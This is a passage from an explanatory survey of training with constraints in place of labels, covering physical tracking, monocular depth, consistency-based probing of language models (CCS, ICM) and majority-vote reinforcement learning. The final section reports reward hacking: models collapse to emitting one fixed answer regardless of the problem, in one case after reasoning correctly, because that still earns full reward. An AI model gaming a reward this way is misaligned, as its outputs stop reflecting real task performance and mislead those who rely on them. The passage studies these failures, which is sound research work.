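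With this scoring, the network reached a correlation of 95.4%. A supervised network reached 80.5%, but it had overfitted, scoring 99.8% on its training data. The dataset had just 11 trajectories, with the first half of each used for training and the second half for testing. Stewart and Ermon expected a well-trained supervised network to be nearly perfect, so the experiment is not evidence that constraints work better than labels.

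### If Peach appears, so does Mario

The third experiment used a logical rule. The images contained up to four video game characters at random, except that Mario always appeared if Peach did. One network had to detect Peach and another had to detect Mario, and the constraint was that a positive answer from the Peach network required one from the Mario network. Two networks that answer yes for every image satisfy this rule, so Stewart and Ermon added three terms:

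- a penalty if a network's answer changes when the image is flipped, so that it responds to a character's presence and not its location
- a reward for variation in each network's answers across a batch of 16 images
- a penalty that favors a balanced mix of the three permitted results: neither character, only Mario, or both

Training failed if any of these terms was missing. (In the printed formula for the third term, the two thirds that should set the balance cancel out, so it probably contains a sign error.)

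Even with all three terms, a false solution remained: the Mario network could be right whenever Peach was present and wrong whenever she was absent. The rule does not constrain images without Peach, and swapping "neither" with "only Mario" leaves the outputs as varied as before.

The researchers excluded this solution by changing the networks instead of the loss. Each network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and has to base its answer on the single cell with the strongest features. If the Peach network detects Peach, the Mario network can't use any cell within two spaces of the one the Peach network used. To produce the false solution, the Mario network would have to answer yes when both characters are present and no when Mario is alone. It can't distinguish the two cases because the cells around Peach are excluded and Mario looks the same in both.

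The rule's contrapositive, that Peach is absent if Mario is, suggests another false solution, in which the "Peach" network could detect Mario's absence and the "Mario" network could detect Peach's. Training did not produce this solution, perhaps because a single cell shows a character's presence more directly than its absence. The trained networks identified both characters correctly in all 128 test images.

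### Learning the constraint from simulated outputs

Some constraints are hard to write as formulas, such as the positions a person's joints can take during a kick. Ren and colleagues developed *adversarial constraint learning*, which learns the constraint from examples of valid outputs. These examples can come from a simulator, and they are not labels because they are not paired with the training images.

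The method trains two networks against each other. A discriminator $D$ learns to give high scores to simulated outputs and low scores to the outputs of the main network $f$, while $f$ learns to raise its own scores:

$$\min_f \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{simulator}}[D(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(f(x))]$$

If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can't distinguish the outputs of $f$ from the simulated ones, so the two have the same distribution. This rules out constant outputs without a separate sufficiency term, as long as the simulated outputs vary. However, matching the distribution doesn't guarantee that $f$ gives each image the right output.

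Ren and colleagues first tracked a pendulum in a 170-frame online video. Each swing took about 12 frames, so they simulated swings of 10 to 14 frames. Again the main network processed each frame separately, so it could not just reproduce a typical swing. On held-out frames, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 96.3%, compared with 96.6% for a hand-written constraint. However, the network can't learn from the simulated examples which side is left, because a mirrored swing is also valid.

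The second task was to locate the hips, knees and feet of people doing a jump and side kick. Their legs roughly form a widening trapezoid during this movement, which is easy to simulate. The network trained on 28 short groups of frames, and the researchers varied how many had labels. The table gives the percentage of joints that the network placed within a tenth of the person's body size from the true position, averaged over the six joints.

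| Labeled groups | Labels only | Labels and simulated poses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 66 |
| 1 | 52 | 83 |
| 3 | 75 | 85 |
| 7 | 84 | 90 |
| 28 | 93 | 95 |

Without labels, the network found the right shape for the legs but shifted all the joints by a constant amount. The people were not exactly in the center of the image, and the discriminator still classified a slightly shifted pose as valid. This is the same kind of ambiguity as the pillow's unknown zero height. A single labeled group removed the shift, which helps explain why the first few labels were so valuable.

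### A small ball in noisy video

Hovad and Engsig-Karup (2026), in *Physics-Informed Tracking (PIT)*, trained a network to track a bouncing ball in synthetic videos. The network locates the ball in three consecutive frames and also reconstructs the images. A physics module computes a trajectory consistent with gravity and bouncing, and the loss is the distance between this trajectory and the positions the network predicted. A supervised version compares the trajectory with the true positions, velocities and bounces.

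The label-free loss penalizes a constant output only slightly. At the scale of these videos, gravity accelerates the ball by about 0.78 pixels per frame squared. If the network outputs the same position three times, the physics module moves the middle one by 0.39 pixels and leaves the others unchanged, for an average loss of 0.13 pixels. A longer window would increase this penalty. With Stewart and Ermon's fit, using five frames instead of three multiplies the loss of a constant output by six.

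The reconstruction loss may do little to make the network find the ball, because the ball covers only about 13 of the image's 50,176 pixels and leaving it out barely raises the loss. An extra term gives more weight to the area around the ball. Without labels, that area is wherever the network predicts the ball to be, which could be an empty patch that is easy to reconstruct.

Without labels, the tracker did not work reliably. On clean videos, errors with the physics loss ranged from 8 pixels to over 50, depending on the configuration. With neither labels nor the physics loss, the lowest error was 6.9 pixels, so adding physics did not clearly help. With noise, every label-free configuration had an error above 50 pixels. Always guessing the center of the image would give an average error of about 55 pixels in each direction if the ball were equally likely to be anywhere. The best supervised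 configurations had errors of 0.3 to 0.4 pixels, even with noise.

Even the label-free results benefited from labels, because Hovad and Engsig-Karup used the true positions in 50 validation videos to choose the best training epoch for each measure. They suggest that the physics loss may have taken effect too late. Its weight increases gradually, so the network can first settle on positions that look plausible but violate the physics.

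### Depth from ordinary video

A moving camera provides far more constraints than a falling object, because geometry links most pixels in one frame to pixels in the next. *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video* (Zhou, Brown and colleagues, 2017) used this to train a network that estimates the distance to every point in a single image. During training, a second network estimates how the camera moved between frames.

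Together, the two estimates determine where each point should appear in a neighboring frame. If the depth network assigns depth $D(p_t)$ to pixel $p_t$, the point should appear at

$$p_s \sim K \, T \, D(p_t) \, K^{-1} p_t$$

The matrix $K$ describes the camera's optics, such as its focal length, and $T$ describes the camera's movement. From right to left, $K^{-1}$ turns the pixel into a line of sight, $D(p_t)$ places a point along that line, $T$ expresses the point's position relative to the moved camera, and $K$ projects it back onto the image. (The symbol $\sim$ means that the two sides are equal up to a common factor, which the projection removes.)

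The training program takes the color at this position in the neighboring frame and compares it with the original pixel. Doing this for every pixel gives a reconstructed image $\hat{I}_s$, and the loss is the total difference from the real image $I_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s \sum_p |I_t(p) - \hat{I}_s(p)|$$

The images rule out some trivial solutions. When the camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so giving every pixel the same depth produces a poor reconstruction. Predicting no camera movement also fails, because the frames differ. But on a blank wall, many depths give the same color. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term that favors smooth changes in depth, which spreads depth information from textured areas into blank ones.

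### When the right depth violates the constraint

The loss assumes that nothing in the scene moves, that every point is visible in both frames and that surfaces look the same from every angle. Real videos often violate these assumptions, and then even perfect depths give a high loss. Zhou and colleagues trained a third network to give each pixel a weight $E$ between 0 and 1, so that pixels that violated the assumptions could count less in the loss.

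This creates a trivial solution in which all the weights are zero. To exclude it, they added a penalty of $-\log E$ per pixel, multiplied by a constant $w$. For a pixel with color error $e$, the loss is $E e - w \log E$. The weight that minimizes this loss is 1 if the error is at most $w$ and $w/e$ otherwise, so a pixel with a large error counts less, but its weight never reaches zero.

On KITTI, a collection of driving videos with laser depth measurements, these weights reduced the average error from 22.1% to 20.8% of the true depth. But *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018) reports that later versions of the program worked better without them. In that paper's own model, the error was 12.3% with similar weights and 12.0% without any masking.

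Godard and colleagues changed the constraint. A point may be hidden behind a tree in the next frame but visible in the previous one. Averaging the color errors over both frames then penalizes the correct depth, so they used only the smaller error. This resembles the change in distant supervision from requiring every sentence to express a relation to requiring at least one to do so. The change reduced the baseline's depth error from 14.0% to 12.2%.

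A car that drives ahead of the camera at the same speed causes a more serious problem, because it stays in the same place in the image. In a static scene, only a point infinitely far away stays fixed as the camera moves forward. The depth network therefore learns to place such cars at an infinite distance, which leaves holes in its depth maps. This error fully satisfies the constraint, but it is dangerous in a self-driving car.

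To prevent this, Godard and colleagues ignore any pixel that matches the neighboring frame at least as well without being moved. Let $e_{\text{moved}}$ be the pixel's color error in the better of the two reconstructed images, and $e_{\text{still}}$ its error in the better of the two neighboring frames as the camera recorded them. The pixel counts only if

$$e_{\text{moved}} < e_{\text{still}}$$

This test, called auto-masking, also removes whole frames when the camera is still, for example at a traffic light. When the training data included such frames, the full model's error was 11.6% and the baseline's was 14.6%.

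The masked loss by itself also allows a trivial solution, but the training procedure excludes it. If the motion network predicts that the camera never moves, the reconstruction equals the neighboring frame, so no pixel passes the test and the color loss is zero. Constant depths would make the smoothness term zero as well. Gradient descent doesn't push the network directly toward this solution, because the mask switches abruptly between 0 and 1 and so provides no gradient. Training instead improves the match for the pixels that still count.

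Auto-masking remains in use. *MonoPP* (2024), a system for cars that estimates depth in real units, applies it during training and also uses it to discard invalid depths from its teacher network.

### The missing scale

Video from a single moving camera does not determine how large a scene is. An exact half-size model of a street would produce the same video as the street if the camera moved half as far. If all depths and the distance the camera travels double, the loss does not change, because every point still appears at the same pixel.

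Zhou and colleagues handled this symmetry during evaluation. For each test image, they multiplied all the predicted depths by one number so that their median matched the true median. A car does not have the true median, so it needs another source of scale. Training on pairs of images from two cameras provides one, because the distance between the cameras is known. The camera's height above the road could also provide scale.

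The symmetry can also interfere with other terms in the loss. If the smoothness term penalizes differences in depth, halving all the depths halves the penalty without affecting the reconstruction, so training can gradually shrink the scene. Godard and colleagues divide the inverse depths by their average before applying the smoothness term to them, so rescaling the scene no longer reduces the penalty.

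The table compares errors on KITTI, again as an average percentage of the true depth.

| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| Measured depths, early supervised network | 20.3% |
| Video, 2017 method in an updated version | 18.3% |
| Video, 2018 method | 11.5% |
| Image pairs from two cameras, 2018 method | 10.9% |
| Video and image pairs, 2018 method | 10.6% |
| Measured depths, best supervised network compared | 7.2% |

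The label-free methods overtook early supervised networks but not the best ones. The results for video alone were also corrected using the true median depth. The 2018 network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Without them, its error on video rose from 11.5% to 13.2%, so gold labels from a different task accounted for part of its accuracy. It also failed on reflective surfaces, where a change of viewpoint changes the color.

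### Physics as a reward for video generators

Constraints suit video generation better than tracking in one respect. A tracker has to recover one particular trajectory, but a video generator may produce any physically possible motion, so the constraints don't have to single out one right answer. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) introduces NewtonRewards, which further trains an already trained generator by rewarding it for obeying Newton's laws.

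Programs compute the rewards from the generated video, using optical flow (the movement of pixels between frames) as a proxy for velocity and visual features as a proxy for mass. One constraint requires constant acceleration, and the other requires the object's mass to stay constant. The rewards are unreliable when these estimates are wrong, and a generator could learn to exploit the errors.

Constant acceleration alone would allow the generator to make the object disappear, because an empty scene has no acceleration to penalize. Conservation of mass should prevent this, but an object that never moves satisfies both constraints, with a constant acceleration of zero. For the pillow, the known value of gravity excluded that solution. In a generated video, gravity's value in pixels depends on the frame rate and the object's distance from the camera, which the generator can vary. Starting from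 a generator that already produces moving objects makes a still video less likely, but the two constraints alone don't rule it out.

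## Eliciting a language model's knowledge through consistency

A statement and its negation can't both be true, so correct judgments about them satisfy a constraint, much as the heights of a thrown pillow lie on a parabola. Researchers have used such constraints to get correct answers from language models without using labels. Models learn a lot from their training text, but they also learn to repeat common misconceptions. People can correct these with labels only if they know the answers themselves. Researchers hope that consistency will also work when people don't know the answers.

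### A probe that satisfies negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for answers in a model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its activations, called a probe. It has four steps:

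1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".
4. Train a linear probe that converts the activations into a probability that the text is true.

If the two probabilities for a question are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss is

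$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the penalty from the spam pairs, and it has the same trivial solution of ½ for everything. The second is a sufficiency term that rewards confidence, and it adds 0.25 when both probabilities are ½. On its own, the second term would allow a probability of 0 for both texts, but the first term would then be 1. A constant probe reaches its lowest loss, 0.2, by assigning 0.4 to both texts, while a confident and consistent probe can get close to zero.

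Step 3 is meant to exclude another wrong solution. A probe could detect only the last word and output 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No", which also gives a loss of zero. Subtracting the averages removes much of this difference between the two groups.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' direct answers were 67.2% accurate, after an adjustment that made each answer equally frequent, and a probe trained on gold labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also wanted CCS to stay accurate when the prompt misled the model. In one model, UnifiedQA, placing wrong answers earlier in the prompt reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models.

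As with the spam filter and its opposite, the loss doesn't determine which output means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations and reported the higher accuracy, so they used gold labels to choose between them. They suggest that conjunctions could, in principle, settle the choice without labels. A true statement joined to a false one by "and" is false, so the two truth values aren't interchangeable.

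### The probe finds whatever is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the constraint, even one unrelated to truth, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. If $h$ is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, the probabilities $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero.

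A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any set of questions, replacing each question's two probabilities p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike, which the original version did not. Any probe can therefore be turned into any classifier without changing its loss.

These proofs do not show that training will find an arbitrary solution, or that a linear probe can represent one. CCS could still find truth if that were the easiest feature to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other features to the prompts to see which one the probe would learn. Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind.

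In one test, they appended "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, at random. The probes were supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%. Many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. (They may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the proposed answer.)

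A subtler version of the experiment included no opinion on the text being classified. In the examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and was correct except on texts about companies, which she always misclassified because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then answered as Alice would on new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

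A feature's *salience* is its prominence in a model's representations. Salience may explain CCS's successes as well as its failures. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data vary most. When applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, it reached 70.1% accuracy in the original experiments, only 1.1 points less than CCS, although it has no consistency term. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed far more often than one would expect from their accuracies alone. CCS's accuracy thus seems to come mostly from the paired texts and very little from the constraint.

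*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by clustering the activations and normalizing each cluster separately. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would solve the problem. To predict internet text, a model must represent what many different people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can also be consistent.

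### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that depends on what the model has learned. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds predictable from one another, then trains the model on those labels. (A pretrained model has only learned to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant.) The score for a set of labels is

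$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I$$

The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. To compute each term, the model assigns a probability to one example's label, given the other labeled examples in its prompt. $I$ counts violations of a simple logical rule, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I$.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

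1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label these four claims as true or false, but only four satisfy the logical rule that exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true. Two of the four favor honesty in one pair and cheating in the other, so the labels in one pair do not help predict those in the other. The other two are the right labeling and its reverse, and both follow a single pattern. CCS does not determine which of these two is right, but the model assigns a higher probability to the right one because it learned what "harmless" and "true" mean during pretraining.

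Mutual predictability also has a trivial solution, which is to give every example the same label. For comparisons like these, the logical rule excludes that solution. Without the rule, the search almost always reached it on a dataset of paired replies, but rarely on a dataset of factual questions. For math problems, the rule is only that two different answers can't both be correct. Labeling every answer false satisfies this rule, so something else has to prevent the trivial solution.

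No computer could check every labeling of a realistic dataset, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this breaks the logical rule, try the permitted combinations for the conflicting examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks over time, and return to step 2.

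Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape local maxima. The search can also relabel earlier examples, so even starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

### Results with Llama and Claude

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 models. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong, and the model judges whether a proposed answer is true. In GSM8K, it judges proposed solutions to grade-school math problems. In Alpaca, it decides which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. In the fourth task, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote.

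The table gives the percentage of test examples that the trained models judged correctly. The supervised models learned from gold labels, except on Alpaca, where they learned from one person's judgment per example. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI.

| Task | Supervised | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
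| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 | 68.0 |
| Author gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | – | 79.7 |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks and beat the human labels on Alpaca. Author gender is the most relevant test for tasks beyond human ability, because five annotators were only 60% accurate at it. Wen and colleagues also found that labels with the same error rate as ICM's, but with the errors placed at random, worked much less well. This suggests that ICM's mistakes tend to follow the model's understanding of the task.

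They then tried to train an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A pretrained version of the model labeled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and used its scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The 5,000 pairs were too long to fit in a prompt, so the researchers divided them into groups and relabeled each group with a model trained on the others, as Surdeanu and colleagues had done for entity pairs.

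A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on human labels. A production reward model for Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants about the same average score. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

The researchers tested ICM on a task they had designed to be impossible. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favored poems about the sun. ICM can only find labels that reflect a concept already salient to the model.

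### A simpler method on more data

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested which parts of ICM mattered. The paper measured how far each method closed the gap between an untrained model and one that used gold labels. For example, if the two models score 60% and 80%, a method that scores 75% closes three quarters of the gap.

Just putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. The examples show the model what kind of task it has to do, even though their random labels can't teach it the right answers.

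Their best method, consistent bootstrapping, leaves out the mutual predictability score. The model labels some examples, and a program corrects any contradictions in favor of the most confident answer. The corrected examples then go into the prompt for labeling the next batch. With about 2,000 training examples, the method closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning.

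The result did not hold with about 30,000 examples. Gold labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points, but the unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that training on this scale probably teaches the model new things, whereas consistency can only bring out what it already knows. They did not test ICM with this many examples.

They also found that the logical rule leaked gold labels into the TruthfulQA experiment. If two answers to the same question had the same gold label, the rule required them to receive the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. These share a gold label, so under the rule, recognizing one as wrong is enough to label the others. This makes ICM's 90.9% hard to interpret,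 although Wen and colleagues report that removing the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and original settings, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels. The search was also slow, because checking each new label means recomputing the probabilities of all the others. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

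### Three harder kinds of dataset

The datasets in these experiments were favorable because they had roughly as many true examples as false ones, every example had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that lack each of these properties. It tests CCS, principal component analysis and bootstrapping, which stands in for ICM because ICM takes more compute. It also tests easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on gold labels for an easy task (here, comparing the size of numbers) and applies it to a harder one.

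To test salience, they took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and modified one of the two at random. Adding a character who agreed with the chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two. Models are known to favor answers that somebody in the prompt agrees with, so the character's agreement was probably the most salient feature.

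Another dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was a question about a statement's accuracy, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, so a developer could not rely on those methods to check facts.

The second challenge was imbalance, because training data for detecting malicious computer commands is usually mostly safe examples. Canavan and colleagues measured the probability that a method ranks a random safe sequence of commands above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalization, which reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

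For CCS, the normalization step can make imbalance worse. If every claim in the training data is correct, the text that affirms it is always true and the text that denies it is always false. Subtracting the averages to remove the difference in wording then also removes the difference in truth. The probes got worse when all the training solutions to math problems were correct. But they did about as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect, where the same argument predicts they should also get worse.

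The third challenge mixed math solutions with political value judgments that have no objective answer. A good method would be confident about the math and uncertain about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the math, which would be 100% if every political claim received the same middling score. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked the math solutions well. The confidence term is a likely cause of CCS's low result. It penalizes answers near ½ to exclude the trivial solution, but ½ is the appropriate answer for a value judgment.

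Combining many probes, or training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy task, helped only in some cases. For instance, combined probes based on principal component analysis were the only ones to favor factual accuracy over political leaning. A developer might not notice when a probe fails, because these methods are most useful when nobody has gold labels to check them against.

### Coherence as regularization

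Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \dots + \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

This is the logarithm of the answers' joint probability under the model if the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only approximately true of language models. The negative of this logarithm is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so the most coherent answers are those the model can compress most.

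Qiu and colleagues give an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% divide equally among the four combinations of two other burger sauces and two other fries sauces. Each of these other sauces is chosen by 35% of people, so it is more popular for its food than mayonnaise. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, with a joint probability of 30% compared with 17.5% for each other combination.

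ICM's score differs because it predicts every answer from *all* the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose only 1% of people choose mayonnaise for both foods, and the rest divide equally as before. Coherence now gives the other combinations a higher score, since each has a probability of almost 25%. Mutual predictability still scores mayonnaise highest, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain. It can therefore give a higher score to improbable answers that support one another. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about beliefs that justify each other in a circle.

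The main theorem concerns training with $N$ gold labels plus a penalty for incoherence. If $P(\pi)$ is the prior probability of a complete set of answers $\pi$, training maximizes

$$\text{accuracy on the } N \text{ labels} - \sqrt{\frac{-2 \log_2 P(\pi) + \log_2 e + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The guarantee becomes more certain as $\delta$ gets smaller. For very small $\delta$, the theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy. This bound is highest when the prior has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample.

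That assumption is questionable because a pretrained model approximates the text people write, which may differ from the truth. If a misconception is widespread and fits well with other things people say, the coherent answer may be false. Qiu and colleagues reply that most false but internally coherent systems of belief contradict the pretraining data and so have low coherence from the start. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the right answers.

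Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case bound can still perform worse than another on typical problems, and they did not compare coherence with other regularizers. Methods like ICM also maximize coherence without the term for gold labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that omitting this term is equivalent to including it under certain conditions, because the pretrained model already reflects its earlier training, but they have only a heuristic argument.

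In a small experiment, the researchers repeatedly resampled a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its answers to other problems as examples. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run came about halfway through and averaged 45.9%. The researchers suggest stopping early to avoid optimizing coherence too far, but choosing the best round by its accuracy requires gold labels.

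## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Internal coherence maximization checks whether a model's answers to different questions fit together. A simpler constraint is that a model's answers should agree when it answers the same question many times. In 2025, researchers turned this constraint into a reward for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries responses and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Accuracy on math problems rose sharply without gold labels, but it often collapsed with longer training because a model can also earn the reward by giving every problem the same answer.

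### One training step

Language models usually learn to reason from gold answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the gold answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the gold answer with the model's own most common answer. They call the method *test-time reinforcement learning*, because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers, before it takes the test. For each problem, a training step works as follows:

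1. Sample 64 responses from the model, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. Find the most common final answer and use it as a pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*.
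5. Adjust the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, five give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20. The average reward is 5/8 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each response with the answer 12 has an advantage of 0.77 and each of the others has an advantage of −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, training on this problem makes the model less likely to give it.

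### What voting amplifies

Voting amplifies whatever the model already favors. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 60% of the time. With three votes, this answer wins if two or three responses give it, which has a probability of

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

The 40% answer wins the other 35.2% of the time. With 15 votes, the 60% answer wins about 79% of the time. These numbers are the same whichever answer is correct.

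Each step changes the probabilities for the next vote, so the effect accumulates. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average step for two answers and three votes. If an answer has probability $p$, the logarithm of its odds changes in proportion to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive above one half and negative below it, so the 60% answer tends toward 100% and the 40% answer toward 0%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that, for any number of answers, the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1.

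Accuracy can still improve if the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose there are 100 problems with two possible answers each. If the model is right 60% of the time on 70 of them and 40% of the time on the other 30, its average accuracy is 54%. Once the model always gives the answer it initially gave most often to each problem, its accuracy is 70%.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that Zuo and colleagues trained a model to be more accurate than its own initial majority vote. Before training, majority voting by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 66.4% accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. After training, a single response was right 83.4% of the time. Training could not have beaten the initial vote if the model's answers to each problem had evolved separately, so what it learned from some problems must have helped it with others.

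### Gains on tests and on new problems

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of single responses before and after test-time training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
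| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small in science. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test also raised its accuracy on the others. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the votes may not have caused the whole gain. Ding cites earlier work in which even random rewards improved some base models.

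In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward but trained and tested on different problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three datasets and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best, training on votes roughly doubled the base model's accuracy with each training set. With 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from past AIME competitions, it matched the best result from training on gold answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached 75% of the final accuracy from training on gold answers.

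### The collapse

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training on gold answers continued to improve the model. As accuracy fell, the reward for agreement jumped toward its maximum, because the model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The same thing happened on MATH when training went through the data more than twice.

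Shafayat and colleagues explain that a model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every question. This is the same kind of trivial solution as in the spam pairs and walking man examples, but here the model starts far from it and takes hundreds of training steps to reach it.

The model may still be able to solve the problems after the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science problems. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times, it then gives 0 as its final answer and receives the full reward.

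Ding reports that a systematic 2026 study by He and colleagues found such training stable with up to 128 problems, while 512 or more consistently led to collapse. Models that were less certain at the start did worse. Zuo and colleagues may have been able to train on AIME for 80 rounds without collapse because they used only 30 problems.

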